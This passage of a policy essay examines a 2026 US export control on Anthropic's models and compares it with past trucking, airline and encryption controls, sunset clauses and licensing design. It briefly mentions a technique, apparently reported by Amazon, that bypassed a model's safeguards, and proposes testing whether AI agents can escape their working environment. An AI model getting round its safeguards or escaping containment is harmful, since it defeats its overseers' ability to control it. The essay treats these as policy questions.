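Both grounds also depended on counting the use of a model as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The rule would fit a model's weights fairly well, but a customer never receives the weights, only answers to questions sent over the internet. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend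 export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department did not yet have this power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects one reply the government could have made, that a foreign rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation (training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions). The article compares this to reconstructing ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes recover a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the regulations still do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

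Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build a cyberattack tool. That could justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block them, which was disputed. He considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

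### A lawsuit that ended with the control

Legion LegalTech, a start-up that uses Anthropic's models in its litigation software, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against it. Legion, which had employees in Canada, argued among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

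Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the judge never ruled on whether using a model is an export. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case was also about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

A short control can therefore leave a more lasting precedent than a long one. If the order had lasted a year, a court might well have struck it down. Because it lasted eighteen days, the department can use the same legal theory again, and the next company will have to challenge it from the beginning.

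### No end date and no outside approval

Trump did not declare a national emergency over the models, so the National Emergencies Act did not apply. If he had declared one that day, it would have lapsed on 12 June 2027 unless he renewed it. The licence requirement had no such annual deadline. The word "interim" in the first legal ground implies a temporary measure but does not set an end date. Unless Lutnick had put one in the letter, the requirement could have continued until his department withdrew it, a court set it aside or Congress passed a law against it.

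The control ended in its third week, so an annual deadline would have made no difference, though it would have mattered if the talks had failed and officials had moved on to other business. The public could read the private letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that no interagency review of the order had taken place or was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the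 Commerce Department, did such assessments. A US official also told Axios that the government had run its own tests. Neither statement establishes that officials finished any tests before sending the letter, and they had only about a day between Jassy's warning and the first demands to Anthropic.

Legally, the department could have lifted the control as easily as it imposed it, but in practice more people took part in ending it. According to the official, CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, and the heads of several agencies then gradually approved the later ones. Officials imposed the control in a day and took eighteen days to remove it, which is a small example of the asymmetry that the ratchet argument depends on.

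### How the control ended

Senior Anthropic engineers arrived in Washington on Sunday 14 June, but the first talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no developer can build these yet, so if the government had held to this demand, the control could have lasted indefinitely.

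On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the control, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. More than 100 American companies and institutions could now use the model, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government did not explain how it had chosen them. Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, stayed offline. This makes some sense if officials trusted the partners more than the safeguards, but it left most customers waiting.

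Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If that judgment applied to the old safeguards too, it is harder to see why the models had to stay offline for so long.

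Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, tell the government about malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

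Anthropic described its own commitments in more detail. It said it would give the government early access to any model that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, and let officials test the safeguards before a broad release. It would also provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Anthropic set no end date for these commitments. Some of them continued earlier work, since the company had been testing models with the government for nearly two years.

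Several things probably helped end the control quickly. Anthropic had engineers it could send to Washington and enough money to survive a few weeks without its best products. Its customers noticed the loss immediately. Some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to rely less on American AI. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, by the former export-control official William Reinsch, argues that strict controls encourage foreign buyers to find other suppliers and foreign countries to develop their own. No published account describes a rival lobbying to keep the models offline. OpenAI's chief executive said nothing publicly at first, and his company soon faced a restriction of its own.

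### The staged release of GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed without receiving an is-informed letter.

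On 26 June about 20 companies got access, each with the government's approval. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. It had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but not that the government would approve each customer. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and did not want it to become the "long-term default", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", DW reports.

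The White House cleared a wider launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI, which scheduled it for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The limited release had lasted thirteen days. The episode shows that the June control had affected more than one company and that a second restriction could end quickly once officials had finished their tests.

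### What remained afterwards

The June control clearly meets Higgs's first two conditions for a ratchet, a large expansion of government power and a real retreat. It is harder to judge whether that power settled above its old path, because Trump had signed the executive order on voluntary reviews ten days before the letter. Some early access for officials would therefore have come anyway, and only what the control added to that access counts as a ratchet.

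| What remained after 30 June | Explanation of persistence it best supports |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise of early access to future models | Continuing danger, since each new model may have new abilities; security agencies also gain |
| Lutnick's right to restore the restrictions | Legal default, since it has no published end date |
| The claim that using a model can be an export | Legal default, since no court has ruled on it |
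| Officials' reported power to choose who gets new models early | Gain to the agencies, if the reports are right |

The promise of early access is the hardest to classify. An honest regulator would want it, and so would an agency that mainly wanted new hacking tools before anyone else. Anthropic might gain from a common standard it helped write, although it wanted the rules to apply equally to all frontier developers. A start-up would find it much harder than Anthropic would to provide dedicated staff and computing power for government tests.

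The legal precedent lets officials pressure companies without imposing another control. Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already concluded by 26 June that the process was really compulsory preapproval.

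Evidence conflicts on whether the government has continued to choose customers. In July, CNBC's sources said the government was taking control of which organisations got the newest models, and one expected companies to need explicit approval for each partner. A White House official denied this and told CNBC that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). OpenAI's experience a few weeks earlier makes the denial hard to accept in full but does not prove that the practice continued.

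The government kept the August framework for the voluntary review secret, so the framework did not settle the question. Fortune (2026) reports that it covered closed models that had state-of-the-art abilities and posed a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. Developers were supposed to submit models nearly ready for launch. The exemption for open-weight models, also reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), spares many of the leaders' smaller competitors. Some small and open-source developers still feared that customers would prefer models that seemed to have government approval. If they were right, the leaders could gain from being the only ones reviewed.

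Later releases suggest that the government has not kept Anthropic's general models off the market. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company made Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September. Mythos 5.1 stayed limited to vetted partners, but Anthropic had restricted its Mythos models before the June control, so the control may not be the reason.

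The public could easily miss another request or order. Is-informed letters are private, and a company that agrees to a voluntary delay need not announce it. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued in September to enforce its request for information about the framework. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether the government is still asking developers to hold models back, or what would lead officials to stop.

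## How earlier controls were kept and then removed

The June 2026 control ended before anyone could build a business around it. American controls on trucking, airlines and encryption lasted for decades, long enough for people to depend on them, but the government later removed most of the controls in each area.

| | Trucking | Airlines | Encryption exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the control | The Great Depression and the railways' losses | The Depression and the military value of aviation | The Cold War |
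| Who gained | Licensed truckers, their unionised drivers and, at first, the railways | The airlines already flying in 1938 | Intelligence and police agencies; foreign software makers |
| How long it lasted | 45 years, with remnants until the 1990s | 40 years | About half a century, with remnants today |
| What ended it | New commissioners, then Congress | Senate hearings, a new head of the regulator, then Congress | Industry lobbying, foreign products and a presidential decision, while a lawsuit was pending |

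Trucking and airline regulations fit the definition of an emergency control only loosely, because Congress put both in permanent statutes after years of lobbying. They are still useful examples of what happens when a crisis leaves some firms with licences that others cannot get.

### Trucking licences

In 1925 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not restrict competition among truckers who crossed state lines. The railways then campaigned for federal limits, because trucks were taking away the railways' most profitable cargo, manufactured goods. Congress's auditing office counted 37 bills to regulate road transport that failed over the next ten years (GAO 1978). That changed during the Depression, when unemployed people bought trucks on credit, freight rates collapsed, and Congress and the public temporarily lost faith in competition.

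Chandler (1967), in *Convenience and Necessity*, traces federal regulation of trucking to an emergency law of 1933, which created a federal coordinator to study the transport industry's problems. The coordinator's draft became the basis of the Motor Carrier Act of 1935. Truckers had opposed federal regulation until about then. Moore, in *Unfinished Business in Motor Carrier Deregulation*, says they changed their minds after the Supreme Court struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act, which had let them write rules limiting competition among themselves. This resembles Higgs's account, in which people try a control in a crisis and then want to keep it.

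The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) ran the new system. Truckers already in business could keep operating if they could document their earlier service, but fewer than a third of some 89,000 such applications succeeded. Anyone else had to pass a test that Breen (1982), in *Regulatory Reform and the Trucking Industry*, summarises in three parts:

- The new service would meet a public need.
- Existing service was inadequate.
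- The new service would not harm existing carriers.

Any interested party could object, and the applicant had to prove that it met every condition. The last condition was the hardest to meet, because a newcomer with lower prices would take customers from existing carriers. If an existing carrier offered to provide the service itself, the commission rejected the newcomer's application.

The commission told critics that it approved more than 80% of applications, although Breen puts the rate at about 70% for 1976. Kafoglis explained in *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking* why a high approval rate proved little. Lawyers presumably told clients not to apply if they meant to compete with an established firm, and many of the licences the commission granted were very narrow, such as permission to serve one new factory.

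### What a trucking licence was worth

The price of a licence measures protection better than the approval rate does. Nobody will pay much for a second-hand licence if anyone can get a new one by filling in a form, but when licences are scarce, a buyer will pay up to the present value of the extra profit a licence brings. Kafoglis imagined a regulator that let a trucker earn a 12% return on $80,000 when the trucker would have accepted 10%. The extra $1,600 a year would make the licence worth $1,600 ÷ 0.10 = $16,000.

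Real licences were worth much more. Kafoglis examined 43 licences that truckers sold without any trucks or buildings between 1967 and 1971. The sellers had paid a total of $776,800 for them and sold them for $3,844,100, after holding them for ten years on average. The sample was small and covered only licences that somebody wanted to buy. Part of the price also reflected the savings from joining two awkward routes, so not all of it was monopoly profit.

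Licence prices also show when the protection ended. *Rail and Truck Reform* (Moore, 1983) gives average prices, in 1982 dollars, of $531,000 in 1977, $370,000 in 1978 and $55,000 in 1979, the year before Congress passed its reform. A recession was hurting truckers around the same time, but Breen pointed out that a temporary slump cannot destroy the value of an asset that brings in profits for decades.

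### How truckers lost their protection

Prices fell early because the ICC had begun to dismantle its own system. Presidents Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter appointed commissioners who favoured competition, and from 1978 they made licences much easier to get. Their decision is hard to explain if agencies mainly want work and budgets, since trucking applications made up about three-quarters of the formal cases the ICC closed in 1966, according to Chandler's figures.

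In October 1979 Senator Howard Cannon warned the commissioners that Congress "was mad as hell" at them for exceeding their powers. He promised a bill within months if they stopped. Moore concludes that Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act of 1980 partly to limit a change that had already happened.

The established carriers and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, fought reform in hearings, in court and in Congress. According to *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation* (Rose, 1988), they were weaker than they looked because the industry's main lobby, the American Trucking Associations, also represented companies that hauled their own goods and truckers who worked under contract. Many of these members wanted fewer restrictions, so the lobby could not unite against every reform bill. Sears, DuPont and Lever Brothers, which paid large freight bills, campaigned for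 reform alongside small businesses and consumer groups.

The 1980 Act shifted much of the burden of proof to the objectors. An applicant still had to show that it was fit to operate and that its service would be useful, but an incumbent could no longer block it merely by proving that it would lose revenue. The results were large:

| | Before reform | After reform |
|---|---|---|
| Applications in a year | 6,746 (fiscal 1976) | 29,311 (July 1980–June 1981) |
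| Share approved at least in part | 69.8% | 95.4% |
| Licences granted to new firms | 468 | 2,452 |
| Interstate trucking firms | 16,000 (1975) | More than 33,000 (1985) |

Rose reports that trucking rates, adjusted for inflation, fell by nearly 20% between 1975 and 1985. A recession and other economic changes also affected rates, but after Florida deregulated trucking in 1980, rates at ten firms there fell by 15% in a study that controlled for fuel prices and type of shipment. The premium that union drivers earned over non-union drivers fell from 50% to 27%.

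In July 1980, trucking companies valued their licences at $785 million on their books, and they had to write off most of that. Tullock thought reformers should compensate people for such losses. The companies got only a tax deduction, but the reform still went through.

They regained some protection. A new ICC chairman took a stricter line from mid-1981, and that October the American Trucking Associations persuaded a federal appeals court that the commission had been granting broad licences without properly checking whether applicants were fit. According to Econlib, the industry and the union also kept Congress from abolishing economic regulation completely. Interstate truckers still needed a certificate in 1991, though it was easy to get. Congress removed most of the remaining federal and state controls in 1994.

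### Airlines and the comparison with California

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 also came out of the Depression. *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2007) describes officials and airline executives as equally eager to replace the "chaos" of the market with government coordination. The military value of aviation made the idea more attractive. The regulator, later called the Civil Aeronautics Board, let sixteen existing national airlines keep their routes and then decided who else could fly and what airlines could charge.

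The Civil Aeronautics Board never admitted another national airline, although passenger traffic grew more than a hundredfold by 1977. Yesterday's Airlines' *The Regulated Era 1938-1978*, a page on an aviation enthusiast's website, counts more than 75 applications for major routes since 1950, none of which the board approved. Smaller airlines could serve minor towns but carried less than 10% of traffic in 1978.

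The board had no power over most flights within a single state, so critics could compare the fares it regulated with those in a freer market. In 1965 Michael Levine found that Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco. It used the same kind of modern aircraft as the regulated airlines, which charged at least $24.65 on the slightly longer route between Boston and Washington.

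Because one cheap route could be a special case, Theodore Keeler estimated the cost of flying many routes. His model predicted unregulated fares to within about 3%. He estimated that regulated fares in 1968 were between 20% and nearly 100% above the long-run competitive cost, with larger gaps on longer routes.

The airlines spent much of this money on extra flights, and the share of seats filled fell from 63% in the 1950s to 48% in the early 1970s, according to Brookings. In Peltzman's view, this spending used up a benefit that had been worth about 10% of revenue to the airlines and their employees until the late 1960s. Most large airlines nevertheless opposed deregulation, though United, the largest, eventually supported it.

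Senator Edward Kennedy made the board's record a political issue with hearings in 1975. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation* recounts that a review committee inside the board then recommended deregulation, and that the Ford administration sent Congress its own bill in October. The chairman of Kennedy's subcommittee also asked GAO to check and update Keeler's work. GAO's report, *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible in the United States*, gave the reformers figures from Congress's auditors.

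In 1977 Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to run the board. Kahn (1986) recalls in *The Theory and Application of Regulation* that he meant to move gradually, partly because airlines had spent forty years in a "protectionist hothouse". After some months he found that partial deregulation created more problems than it solved. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended control over domestic routes and fares and provided for the board to close.

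Braniff, one of the big airlines, expected deregulation to be reversed, so it took as many new routes as it could while it was still allowed to. The expansion helped to bankrupt it. An incumbent can therefore lose money by assuming that governments always take back the powers they give up.

### Encryption and the security agencies

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War, the United States controlled encryption exports as it did weapons exports. A company that wanted to sell strong encryption software abroad needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the NSA. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country.

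The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about 18 hours to try every 56-bit key and about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key. In the early 1990s officials agreed to approve mass-market software quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. By January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, could break such a key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations.

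The NSA feared that strong encryption would prevent it from reading foreign communications, and the FBI feared for its wiretaps. Critics replied that foreigners could already get strong encryption elsewhere. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. But many people never install a separate security program. If popular American software encrypted by default, it would protect careless targets as well as careful ones. The control could therefore be useful to the NSA even though determined people could avoid it.

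Much of the agencies' evidence was secret. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. Thirteen of its sixteen members had received classified briefings, and the committee concluded that the public could debate the policy reasonably without the classified material. It recommended relaxing the controls gradually but keeping some.

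Established software firms wanted the controls removed. Netscape had to make one version of its web browser with strong encryption for Americans and another with weak encryption for most customers abroad. The rule burdened the leading firms without keeping any newcomer out of the American market, so their opposition is what the invented AI market example would lead us to expect. They could also tell Congress that the control was eliminating American jobs, which was more persuasive than complaining about profits.

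President Bill Clinton made the first big concession in November 1996, when he moved civilian encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's control. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for officials with legal authority to obtain a spare key. Officials loosened the control under emergency powers, which were then being used in place of the expired export-control statute.

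Few customers wanted a product with a spare key for the government, and officials dropped that condition for 56-bit products at the end of 1998. By 1999 more than half of the House was sponsoring a bill to free most encryption exports. That September the White House announced it would lift most of the remaining controls. Under the rules of January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

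### The *Bernstein* case

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence, so he sued in 1995. He argued that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that the government could not require permission before he published it.

A federal district judge agreed, and in May 1999 an appeals court panel upheld her decision by two to one. The panel objected that officials could refuse a licence with few limits on their discretion and no prompt review by a court. It ruled only on source code and did not decide how the law should treat finished commercial programs.

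The ruling never became a lasting precedent. The appeals court withdrew it at the end of September, two weeks after the White House announced its change of policy, to rehear the case with more judges. The 2000 rules then let people post source code online if they notified the government, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003. As in the start-up's lawsuit over Fable 5, officials changed the rules before a final judgment could bind them. Another appeals court ruled in April 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, though it left the government room to regulate.

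The lawsuit probably affected the rules on publishing code more than those on commercial products. The companies' lost sales and the majority in the House better explain the changes to the commercial rules. Some reviews, reports and bans on sales to hostile countries remained.

The old limits also remained in software, because programmers kept supporting the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s for compatibility long after the law stopped requiring them. In 2015 researchers found that about a third of secure websites still accepted these keys, and that attackers could trick some modern browsers into using them.

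### Why organised beneficiaries lost

Olson's theory of lobbying predicts that airlines and truckers would beat millions of passengers and shoppers. Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, tried to defend the economic theory of regulation by arguing that regulation ends when it is no longer profitable. The railways fit this argument well. They earned their shareholders an average of only 2.2% a year between 1970 and 1975, and then asked Congress to deregulate them.

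Roger Noll and Michael Levine replied that even that case is difficult for the theory, because the railways had been losing money for years before Congress acted. Unprofitable regulation can therefore last a long time. Trucking fits the theory even less well, because licences were selling for half a million dollars each shortly before the ICC began to open the market.

Derthick and Quirk, in *The Politics of Deregulation*, ask how a diffuse public interest could defeat powerful firms and unions. According to McDonnell's summary in *What caused airline deregulation*, the industries had captured their regulators, but politicians used hearings to expose blatant protectionism, economists supplied the analysis, and presidents appointed reformers to run the agencies. Higgs had wondered why ambitious politicians did not make their names by attacking wasteful protection. Kennedy did so, promising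 cheaper flights, which voters could easily understand.

The order of events in trucking suggests why this worked. Before the legislature voted, the average licence had lost about 90% of its value, falling from $531,000 in 1977 to $55,000 in 1979. Incumbents then had much less reason to spend heavily on defending their licences. They could also hope that a statute would restrain a commission they no longer trusted. An agency with enough discretion can therefore reduce incumbents' reasons to defend a control before the legislature votes on it.

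Derthick and Quirk's account explains trucking better than Peltzman's, but Peltzman's works better for the railways and also fits encryption, where the control was already costing the leading firms money. Vietor (1990) concluded from the history of airline regulation that no single cause is enough. That is probably right, though it makes the theory less useful for predicting which control will be removed next.

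### What the cases suggest about AI

Disagreements among the incumbents helped reformers in both transport industries. Leading AI labs may disagree in the same way over a cap on automated research. Customers could matter as much, since the biggest corporate buyers of AI are in roughly the position that Sears and DuPont were in.

Foreign competition put more pressure on the encryption rules than on the transport controls, because no foreign firm could haul freight within the United States. AI is more like encryption, since an American limit on selling models would push foreign customers towards Chinese open-weight models, and American developers would loudly point this out. A government could instead restrict the foreign models, as the two House committee chairs proposed in November.

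Courts are a less dependable source of help. Bernstein waited more than four years for an appeals court ruling, which the court soon withdrew, and in trucking an appeals court sided with the incumbents. The encryption rulings may not help open-weight developers much if they argue that publishing a model is speech, because a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads source code.

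Transport reformers could abolish economic controls and keep the safety rules, but AI reformers may not be able to do the same. Borenstein and Rose point out that Congress never deregulated airline safety. For trucks, Moore cites federal figures showing that fatal accidents per mile fell by 40% between 1978 and 1989, although opponents of deregulation had predicted more crashes. An AI licence might use a single test to restrict entry and check safety, so abolishing the restriction would abolish the safety check too.

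The 1980 trucking law offers a partial answer, since it still required applicants to be fit but stopped protecting incumbents from lost revenue. An AI licensing body could likewise assess whether a developer's models are safe without considering whether the market needs another developer. Incumbents might still press for a needlessly strict safety test, as incumbent truckers did with the fitness test.

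### Why three cases cannot give a rate

These three cases don't show how often controls last, because they are famous for lasting decades and then ending. Governments would seem to give up controls nearly always if we looked only at those that lapsed quietly within a year, and never if we looked only at those still in force.

The cases are also not independent. The success of airline deregulation encouraged Congress to reform trucking two years later, and some of the same politicians worked on both. Noll (1999) observes in *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform* that the pace of reform dropped sharply in the early 1980s, so the period may also have been unusual. The durations depend on judgement too, since trucking controls lasted 45 years if they ended with the 1980 Act and 59 if they ended in 1994.

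Long-lived controls are also easier to find. Suppose a government creates 100 controls every year, of which 90 last one year and 10 last forty. After forty years, 90 × 1 + 10 × 40 = 490 controls will be in force on any given day, and 400 of them will be the forty-year kind. A researcher who sampled the controls in force that day would find that about 82% were long-lived, even though 90% of the controls the government creates lapse after a year.

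## Terms that make a control easier to end

Drafters can include terms that make an emergency control easier to remove later, but each term counters a particular reason that controls persist. An end date, for instance, helps when legislators have forgotten about a control. It helps less when a company profits from the control, because the company will remember the date and can push for renewal.

### Automatic expiry

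A sunset clause gives anyone who wants to keep a control a regular occasion to lobby. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argued in 2006 that American politicians like temporary tax breaks partly because the companies that benefit have to keep courting them.

The best-known evidence on sunset clauses in emergency laws comes from the USA PATRIOT Act. Congress passed it about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. These provisions gave the government powers over individuals rather than restricting an industry, but they resemble a hasty AI control in that security agencies wanted to keep them. After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of the sixteen permanent in March 2006.

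Section 215 was one of the two that got a new end date. It let the FBI ask a secret court for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation, and from 2006 the government used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Before the 2011 deadline, the Justice Department wrote a description of the programme for members of Congress, but the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House. Many members did not know what they were renewing when Congress extended the section that year. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme to the press. When the next deadline came in June 2015, Congress let the section lapse for two days and then restored it with a ban on bulk collection.

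Section 215 lapsed again on 15 March 2020, and Congress did not restore it. The House passed a renewal by 278–136, and the Senate passed an amended version by 80–16 in May, but Trump threatened a veto, House leaders cancelled their vote, and the chambers never agreed on a text. By then the power was less useful to the agencies. The NSA had shut down its phone-records programme in 2019, and a federal privacy board found that it had cost about $100 million in four years and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. The FBI could also keep using the expired version for investigations that had begun before the deadline. The sunset clause thus ended two of the sixteen original provisions, more than eighteen years after Congress passed them.

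Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has had an end date since 2008. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for only two years, to April 2026. But the surveillance can continue past the end date, because a court approves the programme for a year at a time and its approval stays valid if the law lapses. In April 2024 the court renewed its approval shortly before the deadline, so the surveillance could have continued for about a year even if Congress had not renewed the law. An AI law would have the same gap if orders and licence conditions could stay in force after the power to impose them expired.

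### Fresh evidence at renewal

A control is easier to judge if officials must base each renewal on new evidence, such as tests of the models that companies are running now. Otherwise they can repeat the original finding, leaving it unclear whether the danger has continued.

This requirement fails if outsiders cannot see the evidence, as most members of the House could not in 2011. Officials could publish which tests they ran, when they ran them and roughly what they found, and let outside evaluators with security clearances check the rest. The requirement also fails if the finding is too easy to make. Almost any AI model poses some remaining risk, so an official who only has to find one can renew an order forever. A stricter requirement would make officials show that the remaining risk justifies the burden of the control and explain what has changed since the last renewal.

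### Published criteria and the New York vacancy test

With published criteria, a company knows what it has to do to get a control lifted. The criteria also help officials who fear blame, because if something goes wrong after they lift the control, they can point to the published test the company passed.

How long a control lasts can depend heavily on the test for ending it, as with New York City's rent rules. Rent control there dates back to the Second World War. A 1974 state law allows the city to declare a housing emergency and regulate rents if no more than 5% of its rental homes are vacant, and requires it to end the emergency once vacancy exceeds 5%. The city has measured vacancy about every three years since 1965. The rate was 1.2% in 1968, 4.0% in 1996, 4.5% in 2021, during the pandemic, and 1.4% in 2023. It has never reached 5%, and the rules still cover about a million flats.

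Flats in New York really are scarce, so the rent rules may have lasted because the shortage did. That would not require anyone to fake the numbers or forget about the law. But the rules may also lower the vacancy rate a little, since tenants with low rents are slower to move. In 2023 the rate was 0.98% for rent-stabilised flats and 1.84% for unregulated private ones. Cheap flats would fill quickly anyway, and even the unregulated rate was far below the 5% threshold, so this effect probably did not determine whether the rules continued. For decades the state's rent laws also had end dates, which the legislature kept extending until it removed them in 2019.

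An AI control could have the same problem. Suppose a government capped automated research until AI systems did less than a quarter of the work at leading labs. As the systems improved, that condition would become less likely to be met, even if the labs had learned to automate research safely. A condition based on safety would be more useful, such as a test of whether agents can escape their working environment. If they fail to escape in 300 independent trials, evaluators can be about 95% confident that the escape rate is below 1%, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05.

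An order that demands proof of zero risk will never end, because no number of trials can provide that proof. In June officials reportedly came close to demanding this when they asked Anthropic for safeguards that nobody could bypass. A published test can also be too easy to pass, because a developer can train its models to pass it without making them safer. Officials therefore need some freedom to change the test, and the law should make them give reasons when they do. The law could also require legislators to reconsider the test if no company has passed it after two years.

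### Courts and other decision-makers

A company can use court review to challenge an order that officials keep without good reason, whatever their motive. But judges know little about AI and tend to defer to the government on national security. They are also slow, so a 90-day order may end before they rule, leaving officials free to issue it again. American courts can sometimes still decide the case if the dispute is likely to recur and too brief for an ordinary lawsuit, but the company must be willing to continue after getting its product back.

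LawAI argued that the June order gave Anthropic no due process and that Congress should fix this whether or not the order was wise. The Constitution may provide some protection without a new law. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of limits on AI research, concludes that a requirement for government approval may trigger procedural due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes something away. But a statute can make a challenge much more practical by setting deadlines and putting the burden of proof on the government.

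Another option is to give the renewal decision to a different body, so that it isn't made by an agency with an interest in keeping its powers or by the official who would get the blame for an accident. If Congress had to approve every renewal, a president could also no longer preserve the control by vetoing a resolution to end it, because the control would lapse unless Congress extended it.

The new body may simply agree with the agency. The secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance refused eleven of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. That count understates the court's scrutiny, since its presiding judge reported in 2013 that about a quarter of applications in one three-month period had changed substantially during review. Still, the court normally heard only the government's side. A panel reviewing an AI order should hear from the company and an advocate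 for the public, and should have its own budget for tests.

### Reducing what incumbents can gain

If companies had to disclose their contacts with officials, outsiders could check whether those who benefit from a control are helping to keep it in place. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures while the companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. American lobbying reports name the agencies a lobbyist contacted in a quarter but don't list individual conversations. For an emergency control, the agency could publish the name of every company that asked for it, opposed it or proposed changes, and the date each did so.

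Even a complete list would not prove capture, and companies could avoid the list by going through a trade association or a friendly former official. The list might also discourage useful warnings, since Amazon might have hesitated to report the flaw in Fable 5 if it had expected its name to appear the next week. The agency could keep a technical report confidential for a few months but publish requests about policy promptly.

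Equal treatment makes it harder to use a control against a rival. If one company's model is dangerous, officials should test others of similar ability and either restrict them too or explain the difference. This would have mattered in June, when Anthropic reported that other companies' models could do what officials feared. The rule cannot require identical orders, because sometimes only one company has the dangerous model. A rule that looks equal may also cost a small firm a far larger share of its revenue than it costs a large firm. Companies probably could not rely on the constitution for equal treatment. *Governing AI R&D* considers restrictions on releasing models unlikely to raise equal-protection claims.

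Giving entrants a workable way to get a licence reduces the incumbents' motive to defend the control. In the invented market described earlier, an $8 billion licence kept out a fourth developer, which would have had to spend another $18 billion to enter a business worth $25 billion. If the government paid for some tests and decided faster, cutting the cost of the licence to $6 billion, the developer would spend $24 billion in total and enter. Each incumbent would then earn $2.5 billion a year and pay $0.5 billion to comply, so it would be better off without the control and have no commercial reason to defend it.

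Such a route can fail if the agency has no deadline to answer, or if the leading labs have already booked the few evaluators. Exempting entrants is simpler, but a small company can build a dangerous model too. It is safer to lower fees and speed up decisions than to lower the standard.

### The proposals of 2026

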